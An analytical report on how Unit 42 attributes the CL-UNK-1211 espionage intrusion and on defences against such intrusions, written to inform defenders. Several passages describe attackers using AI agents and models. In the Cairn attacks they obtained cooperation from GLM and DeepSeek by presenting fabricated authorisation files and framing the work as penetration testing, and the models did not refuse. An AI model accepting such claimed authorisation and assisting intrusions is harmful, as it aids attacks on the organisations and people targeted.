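In September 2025, Wilhoit and Falcone's *From clusters to actors* presented Unit 42's three-level attribution framework to other analysts as a way to replace guesswork with scored evidence.

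| Level | What analysts believe | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity cluster (CL) | Certain events belong together | Usually two or more related events, such as the same malware at two banks |
| Temporary threat group (TGR) | A single actor is behind the events | Normally six months of observation, with detailed matches in tools, servers and victims |
| Named threat actor | The actor is distinct from all others, and its motives are clear | Strong evidence from several reliable sources, and high confidence |

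For the two higher levels, analysts use the Diamond Model, which describes an intrusion by its adversary, infrastructure, capability and victim. Naming an actor requires several pieces of evidence under each heading. Creating a cluster requires far less, and Unit 42 can do it without knowing who was responsible or how the whole attack unfolded. In an earlier explanation, Unit 42 said that a cluster cannot skip the middle level.

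Unit 42 can take years to promote a cluster to a named group. It first wrote about CL-STA-0043 in June 2023, made it a temporary group in May 2024, and named it Phantom Taurus after about another year of observation, by which time it had found a connection to China. Unit 42 observed CL-UNK-1211 for about six months, close to the minimum for a temporary group. Time alone is not enough for promotion, since CL-UNK-1068 was still a cluster in March 2026 even though Unit 42 has traced it back to 2020.

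The middle letters of a label give the suspected motivation: STA for state-sponsored, CRI for criminal, MIX for both and UNK for unknown. They can change as evidence comes in. In a hypothetical example from Unit 42, attacks on American medical facilities start out as UNK. After finding that the attackers share tools and servers with a state-backed cluster, analysts combine the two into a state-backed group.

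Unit 42 also gives each piece of evidence a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for its credibility. Data from the company's own sensors starts at A, but analysts can lower the score if an attacker may have interfered with the logging. The CL-UNK-1211 intruders tried to wipe logs and disable security software, so some of the sensor data may deserve less than an A. An internet address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because addresses change hands and can host unrelated services. Analysts can raise that score if the address is built into malware that is still communicating with it during an investigation. The address in SysGoRAT is built into the malware, so it meets at least the first part of that condition.

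Other companies have similar rules. Hilt's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how TrendAI also puts a temporary stage between clustering and naming, partly to avoid "hype-driven labels".

### How espionage can have an unknown motivation

Porat and Fakterman call the activity espionage in their title, although the UNK label means "unknown motivation". The two terms are mostly compatible, because Unit 42 says in its report on CL-UNK-1068 that it uses UNK for clusters it has not yet tied to either a state or cybercrime. The label leaves open whom the intruders worked for, and espionage can also be done for profit, for example by stealing a ministry's mail to sell it.

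Unit 42 assessed both the origin and the motive of the attackers behind CL-UNK-1068, who targeted governments, police, energy companies, airlines and other organisations across South, Southeast and East Asia. It has high confidence that they are Chinese, based on the origin of their tools, traces of language in configuration files and years of consistent targeting. One trace was a token containing Zhang Wei, a common name in China. Anyone could plant the name, but faking the whole pattern since 2020 would be much harder. Unit 42 has moderate-to-high confidence that the attackers' main aim was espionage, but says it cannot fully rule out crime.

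The passages about CL-UNK-1211 that The Hacker News quotes contain no such confidence levels, so readers can't tell whether Unit 42 considers espionage nearly certain or just more likely than the alternatives.

The word "campaign" in the title is harder to reconcile with the framework, which reserves it for coordinated activity with a defined objective. With a cluster, according to the framework, analysts do not yet clearly understand the objective. But Unit 42 seems to use the word "campaign" loosely. Its report on Latin America, for instance, calls the same activity both a campaign and a cluster. The title is therefore not evidence that Unit 42 knows more about CL-UNK-1211 than the label implies.

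### What points to espionage, and what else would fit

The intruders targeted government servers, were interested in official mail and tried to stay on the servers for a long time, which all suggest espionage. Porat and Fakterman say the intruders kept their access to support intelligence-gathering. An extortionist would eventually have to contact the victim, but the published account mentions no ransom demand or sale of data. A thief who wanted computing power would have little use for mailboxes.

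Government targets alone would not rule out a criminal motive. Unit 42 labels CL-CRI-1131 criminal even though it affected federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Government databases can contain identity records that fraudsters will pay for, and a criminal may also break into a ministry simply because its server is easy to enter.

The plan to get into social media accounts also fits several motives. A spy could read a minister's private messages, a fraudster could use the minister's account to advertise a fake investment, and an activist could publish embarrassing messages. Long-term access would also suit an intruder who sells entry to other criminals, since buyers will pay little for access that stops working the next day.

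Even proof that a state received the stolen mail might not show who typed the commands. In their joint warning of October 2026, the FBI and its partners say that the company Integrity Technology Group enabled the intruders they describe, whom they link to the Chinese government.

Unit 42 had better evidence for labeling TGR-STA-1030 a state-backed group. According to The Hacker News' *Asian State-Backed Group TGR-STA-1030 Breaches 70 Government, Infrastructure Entities* (2026), the group worked hours that fit the GMT+8 time zone, used regional tools and language settings, and chose targets in line with events of interest to the region. Unit 42 also knew some of what the group had taken from mail servers, including financial negotiations and updates on military operations, which few ordinary criminals could sell.

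Nothing like this is public for CL-UNK-1211. The keywords in the mail-searching script could be especially useful, because a list of opposition politicians would suggest a different client from a list of social networks. Espionage still best explains the published facts, but the case for a state sponsor is much weaker, and the UNK label reflects that.

### The red-team markers

Hired red-team testers normally agree with the organisation in advance which systems they may attack and when. Often only a few managers know about the test, because the organisation also wants to see whether its staff notice the attack.

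That secrecy makes a false marker useful. Suppose an administrator at the fisheries ministry finds a strange program labelled as part of a security assessment. Nobody told the administrator about a test, but that would be normal during a real one. The administrator may close the alert or leave the program in place to avoid spoiling the exercise, and the intruder gains days or weeks.

The Hacker News reports that the CL-UNK-1211 intruders planted "deceptive" markers to disguise their activity as a legitimate assessment. It lists the markers alongside log wiping and attempts to disable security software, all of which would help an intruder avoid being caught. Real testers sometimes disable security software too, but they have little reason to destroy logs that their client will need to learn from the test.

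However, markers can also come from borrowed tools. Many attackers use software made for security testers, and some of it leaves recognisable traces. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike advises defenders to look for ARTEX's name in commands, cloud account roles and a folder on the disk. An attacker who runs such a tool unchanged may leave a tester's label without meaning to deceive anyone. ARTEX is an unlikely source here because the earliest reported attacks with it date from August 2026, four months after Unit 42's observations of CL-UNK-1211 end, but CyberStrikeAI and other testing tools were available earlier.

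Comments such as "for authorised testing" may also come from an attacker's requests to an AI model. An FBI alert quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* indicates that some attackers describe their work to models as penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission. A model given that description may write the comment at the top of a script, and an intruder who does not read the comments will copy it to the victim's server with the rest of the script. This would fit the conversational notes that Unit 42 found in several scripts.

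The position and wording of the markers could help show whether the intruders left them deliberately. If someone put a separate file naming a testing company or a made-up contract in a folder where administrators would see it, that was almost certainly deliberate. A standard line that also appears in a tool's public version would probably be accidental. Unit 42 has seen the markers, and its interpretation fits the intruders' other efforts to hide. But The Hacker News quotes none of the markers, so outsiders cannot rule out an accident.

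In either case, the markers are little help in identifying the intruders. Unit 42 warns in its framework about false flags, evidence planted to implicate another attacker. A red-team marker is instead meant to persuade the victim that there was no real attack.

### Whether AI-written code hides its author

Analysts sometimes recognise programmers by their habits. Unit 42's framework lists mistakes that help with attribution, including typing errors in code and commands and nicknames that developers leave in their files. A language model rarely misspells words, and it writes in much the same way for thousands of customers.

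Aqua Security's *AI-Generated Malware in Panda Image Hides Persistent Linux Threat* argues that AI makes attribution harder because it strips code of linguistic and structural fingerprints and might even make it look like the work of a particular group. The argument is reasonable, but it is a judgment prompted by one piece of malware, Koske. Scripts may also resemble one another without deliberate imitation if several groups use the same model, and an analyst could wrongly combine those groups into one cluster.

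Recent investigations show that attackers who use AI still leave much evidence about themselves. Help Net Security reports that, in the attacks on educational institutions, Kaspersky used comments in the scripts, the use of a Chinese internet service and the hours at which someone restarted the C2 server to infer that the operator spoke Chinese. An AI agent chose many of the commands, but a person still rented the servers and worked regular hours.

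Using AI can also create new evidence about the operator. According to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, the agent that exposed its own files let Unit 42 read the operator's instructions to it. Unit 42 published two of the operator's aliases. An operator who leaves no comments in malware may still type hundreds of messages to a model, in their own language and with their own spelling.

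Without such records for CL-UNK-1211, the language of the notes in its scripts might still be a clue, because models usually reply in the language of the request. An analyst could learn something from notes in Portuguese but very little from notes in English, since people all over the world use English for programming.

Tools have become a poorer clue to an attacker's identity. iTnews reports that state-linked groups, extortion crews and a person probably working alone in China have all used ARTEX. Attackers had long shared open-source web shells, so AI has made an existing problem worse. Common tools already count as weak evidence in Unit 42's framework.

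Using AI to write scripts probably weakens signatures most when they rely on small, repeated choices, such as file names. The attackers behind CL-UNK-1068 gave their scripts and output files the same odd names for years, which helped Unit 42 connect separate break-ins. A model asked for a new script each time might also choose a new name. In CL-UNK-1211, this problem affects the scripts more than SysGoRAT, whose code and built-in address could still link it to other attacks.

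### Confirmation, and what the company gains

By early December 2026, no government, victim or second security company appeared to have publicly confirmed Unit 42's findings on CL-UNK-1211. The articles by The Hacker News and Maldonado repeat those findings. Under Unit 42's scoring system, evidence counts as "confirmed" only if independent sources support it, so an outsider could rate the account "probably true" at best.

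CyCraft's *CL-UNK-1068* judges with medium-to-high confidence that the older cluster's motive was espionage, which is almost exactly what Unit 42 concluded. But CyCraft cites Unit 42's reports, so its agreement adds little support for that conclusion unless it also had evidence of its own.

Other cases have stronger support. Unit 42's report on CL-CRI-1131 cites earlier reports on the same activity by two other companies, Gambit and CloudSEK. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Unit 42 matched CL-STA-1062 with high confidence to a group that Cisco Talos had tracked separately in Taiwan.

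The lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against the findings. Governments rarely disclose that they have been spied on, and other companies had only seven weeks after publication to check their data. They can search it for SysGoRAT's C2 address, which is public. The case would be much stronger if a second company found the trojan on a different customer's server.

Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the story. The web page of Porat and Fakterman's report lists 11 of the company's products and services above the text, including an "AI Security Assessment". After Unit 42 named Phantom Taurus, Palo Alto Networks' *Defending against Phantom Taurus with Cortex* (2025) promoted the company's products as protection against the group. A frightening new attacker helps to sell such products, and "AI-Powered" in a title attracts more attention than "possibly AI-assisted". This is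 a reason to be careful with the company's wording, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the malware exists, since competitors could easily expose invented malware.

Business interests can also make a company say less than it knows. Claims Journal (2026) carries a Reuters report in which two people familiar with the matter say a draft of Palo Alto Networks' report on TGR-STA-1030 connected the group to Beijing, but the company removed the connection. They say the company feared that Beijing would retaliate against it or its clients, after China had banned software from about 15 American and Israeli security companies.

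Unit 42 may therefore have named no country for CL-UNK-1211 out of caution as well as for lack of evidence, although nobody has reported that it did. The company had not stopped naming China altogether, because it described the CL-UNK-1068 attackers as Chinese in March 2026, a month after the Reuters story. It did not link those attackers to the Chinese government.

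## Detecting and stopping this kind of intrusion

Most of the steps reported for CL-UNK-1211 rely on permissive settings. Administrators can block many of these steps through routine work, and most of the others leave traces that defenders can look for.

Two documents from 2026 give useful advice, although neither concerns CL-UNK-1211. In April, Microsoft published a study of PHP web shells that other intruders had planted on Linux servers. In October, the FBI and its partners published recommendations in AA26-281A, a joint advisory about intruders whom Integrity Technology Group had helped.

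| Step | Control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Planting and using web shells | Limits on what the web server may write and run | Blocks many, reveals others |
| Altering login pages and .bashrc | Checks for changed files | Reveals the change |
| Searching files for passwords | Removal of readable passwords | Leaves less to find |
| Logging in with stolen passwords | Multifactor authentication | Blocks many logins to people's accounts |
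| Running SysGoRAT or a reverse shell | Limits on outgoing connections | Blocks or reveals the connection |
| Wiping logs | Copies on another machine | Preserves the record |
| Planting false red-team signs | A call to whoever would have ordered the test | Exposes the deception |

### Web shells

At the fisheries ministry, the intruder needed the server to store the uploaded program and then run it. An administrator can prevent such a program from running by disabling PHP in the folder for licence scans and denying the website permission to write anywhere else. Publishing systems such as WordPress normally update themselves by writing to their own program folders, so with this restriction someone has to install the updates another way.

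The joint advisory recommends turning off unused services and sanitizing visitors' input to web applications. Sanitizing is meant to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker makes a website send malicious code to other visitors' browsers. Similar caution about visitors' input would have led the fisheries ministry's developer to check the uploaded files.

A web shell can be hard to find afterwards. The intruders in Microsoft's study controlled theirs with cookies, small pieces of data that a browser sends with each request. Routine logs often leave cookies out, and without the right one the web shell did nothing. Some of the shells also assembled the names of PHP functions only while running, so a scanner that looked for suspicious names could miss them.

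In one case, the intruder used the hosting account's control panel, which did not require root rights, to add a scheduled task that rewrote the web shell whenever someone deleted it. An administrator who finds a web shell should therefore check the scheduled tasks as well as delete the file.

Microsoft recommends watching for command prompts started by the web server, especially those used to decode text into a new PHP file. Administrators can also block the web server from starting command prompts unless the website needs them.

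This would have hindered the shell scripts in CL-UNK-1211, but PHP can read files and query databases without starting another program, and the mail-searching script may have worked that way. File permissions are a better defence against that script because a website rarely needs direct access to the mail folders. Even a webmail page can fetch a user's messages through the mail server after the user logs in.

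### Passwords

File checks use fingerprints, short values that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint. If the administrator keeps the fingerprints of the clean login pages on another machine, an hourly comparison will reveal added code within about an hour, while a nightly one could let the intruder collect passwords for a full day.

Login pages suit this check because they should change only when someone updates the website. People edit their own .bashrc files, so some alerts will be false alarms. But few people have command-line accounts on a typical web server, so the administrator can ask them whether they made the change.

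Removing readable passwords is harder, since the website still has to log in to its database. A ministry can move the password to a separate store that supplies it on request, but an intruder using a web shell has the website's permissions and can often request the password too. It helps more to give each website a database account that can reach only its own records, and to never reuse passwords. A reused password let the fisheries intruder reach a second server.

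Administrators can delete passwords from command histories, where they serve no purpose, and then change them in case someone has already copied them. In its November alert about ARTEX, the AI agent framework, the FBI advised organisations to scan for exposed secrets, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*.

The joint advisory recommends multifactor authentication for services wherever possible, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. In Unit 42's analysis of more than 750 serious incidents, techniques such as social engineering and password misuse accounted for 65% of initial break-ins and software flaws for 22%, according to News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026).

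Multi-factor authentication would probably help less against an intrusion like CL-UNK-1211 than those figures suggest. An intruder can use a web shell without logging in to any account, and programs log in to databases with passwords when nobody is there to enter a code. The intruders also looked for mail in the server's folders, where someone with the right file permissions can read it without a mailbox password. A malicious script on a login page could also copy a one-time code and use it immediately.

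Multifactor authentication would still make a stolen administrator's password much less useful a week later. Officials can also protect their social media accounts with an authenticator app or a security key, so someone who can read their email usually can't get in with a password reset alone.

### Outgoing connections, logs and claimed tests

A web server mainly answers requests and starts few connections of its own, so its administrator can list the addresses it needs to reach, such as those that supply software updates, and set the firewall to block outgoing connections to all others. SysGoRAT's connection to its C2 server would then fail, as would a reverse shell to an unlisted computer. A rule that allows outgoing connections to every address on port 443 would not stop either one if it used that port.

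A server that also delivers mail has to reach mail servers all over the world, so the administrator can still restrict port 443 but not the mail port, which AVERAT's developers used for their malware in Taiwan. The administrator can instead look for connections that stay open for hours and for unusually large transfers. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists large transfers among the signs the FBI recommends watching for.

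Legitimate software can also carry an intruder's traffic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China’s Integrity Technology Group*, the intruders described in the joint advisory installed VPN programs on victims' devices to disguise their C2 connections. A search for known malware could miss these programs, but restricting connections to a list of permitted destinations could block their traffic.

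Copying each log entry to a second machine protects the entry from an intruder with root access to the first. The second machine needs different passwords and must refuse requests to delete entries. The intruder can still stop the copying, so the administrator should treat it as a warning if log entries or reports from the security software suddenly stop.

Defenders also need to keep the copies long enough to search them once an intrusion is reported. Porat and Fakterman published their findings about a year after Unit 42 first observed the intruders and more than five months after it last did. A ministry that kept its logs for 90 days would have had none left from that period.

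An administrator who finds signs of a red-team test should call the person who would have ordered it, using a known phone number rather than one from the suspicious file. The organisation can keep real tests secret from most staff by naming one person who knows about all of them and can confirm them. Until that person confirms the test, the administrator should treat the activity as a break-in.

A written authorisation is weak evidence that work on a server was approved. In the Cairn attacks that Unit 42 investigated, every operation generated a file stating that the client had approved the work, according to Help Net Security. The attackers used these files to get the AI models to cooperate, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused. A similar file could mislead an administrator just as easily.

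### Why addresses and file fingerprints age

Security companies and governments publish indicators of compromise, such as network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, so that others can search for the same intruders. These indicators fill about 39 of the joint advisory's 58 pages. Many soon become less useful, because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes and change a script's fingerprint by adding a space.

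Publishing SysGoRAT's C2 address also warns its operators, who have good reason to use a different one in new copies. Published indicators remain useful for searching old logs, and a computer that still tries to reach a known C2 address may have an unnoticed infection.

No published study appears to have measured whether AI makes indicators go out of date faster. The nearest figure is for ARTEX, released by its developer in July 2026. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that by early November, Check Point had identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX control pages, of which 1,608 were still publicly accessible. About 37% were therefore no longer publicly accessible after roughly four months. This is only a rough guide to how long an address stays in use, since some owners may have put the page behind a firewall without moving it, and others may have been legitimate testers.

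AI can make detection rules that look for distinctive lines of code less reliable. A model can rewrite a whole script for each victim, with new names and a new structure, so a rule based on one version may miss the next. AI probably makes little difference to detection by address or file fingerprint, because attackers could already change addresses easily, and simple programs have long been able to make every copy of a file slightly different.

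A rewritten script still has to do the same job. If it reads thousands of messages from a mail folder, a sensor can detect that, whatever the code looks like. But attackers can also use AI to get around sensors. ZeroFox's *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) describes an attacker who almost certainly used commercial AI to develop and repeatedly test ways of evading security software.

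Attackers can use the same tools and flaws for much longer than the same addresses. iTnews' *ASD joins seven-nation alert as US seizes Chinese hacking firm's tools* reports that MicroScan, a scanner described in the joint advisory, has been in use since 2017. The advisory lists eight software flaws, with identifiers dating from 2014 to 2023. In August 2026, CISA added two flaws from 2015 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to ComplianceHub. Fixing a flaw protects a server from anyone who tries to exploit it, whatever address they use.

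### Old defences against faster attacks

Unit 42 thinks AI made the Cairn attacks more numerous but not more complex. The agents exploited familiar flaws such as weak passwords and faulty login checks, so Unit 42 thinks managing passwords well, exposing fewer systems and updating promptly still work as defenses.

The failures of a DeepSeek-based agent that an attacker controlled over Telegram support this view. The Hacker News reports that the agent found 84 installations of one program, but only one ran a version it could try to exploit, and the program's settings blocked that attack. The agent then sampled about 100 installations of another program and found three running vulnerable versions. One of the three had web forms that might have let the agent in, but every form required a login. More than 50 further targets had no usable public form.

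Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that most AI attacks seen so far were "not very successful". Two successful attacks that Ankura describes used no new malware or unknown flaws. According to NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*, CISA's review found that many attackers look for simple, known weaknesses.

The opposing view is that defenders no longer have enough time. In its November alert, the FBI said that some attackers using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The attacks produce a lot of suspicious traffic, but defenders may not be able to coordinate a response before the attackers finish, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

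Unit 42's managers have also argued for this view. At a briefing reported by News Anyway, Sam Rubin said that AI was "breaking" the balance between attack and defence. In the company's tests, AI took 10 hours to find flaws, gain further access rights and steal data, which would normally take human testers about two weeks. Unit 42 also says that AI made attacks four times faster within a year. These figures warrant some caution because the briefing presented early findings from a service the company sells.

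Attacking many targets can also do great harm, even when most attempts fail. iAfrica reports that attackers used ARTEX to try to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments through a backup provider, and that Huntress identified at least 162 that they had compromised, about 7% of the targets.

Amazon's case of the Cairn agents in East Asia fits parts of both arguments. The agents could not get past the university's passwords, but they finally got in through an unknown flaw, for which no update could have existed. Help Net Security's account suggests that older precautions might have limited the damage. The agents used the flaw to write to a file that the system loaded automatically, and their program then ran as root. If the application had run with fewer rights and been unable to change that file, they would have needed another way in.

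Faster attacks therefore weaken defences that depend on people much more than automatic ones. A server can refuse to run uploaded programs at any hour, but an alert that nobody reads until Monday may come too late. Updates also depend on people, and even a prompt update can take much longer than a three-hour attack. ComplianceHub reports that CISA set a three-day deadline in August for fixing one serious flaw. *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (Jones, 2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks' researchers expect security teams to need structural changes to handle the workload.

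For an intrusion like CL-UNK-1211, the first view is more convincing. Spies who want a ministry's future mail have to keep their access, so administrators get another chance each week to notice a changed login page or an odd connection. Speed would matter more if the intruders copied everything on the first night. A ministry can prepare for that by automatically isolating a server when its web server starts an unexpected command prompt, but a contractor's late repair may sometimes trigger the isolation and take the ministry's website offline.
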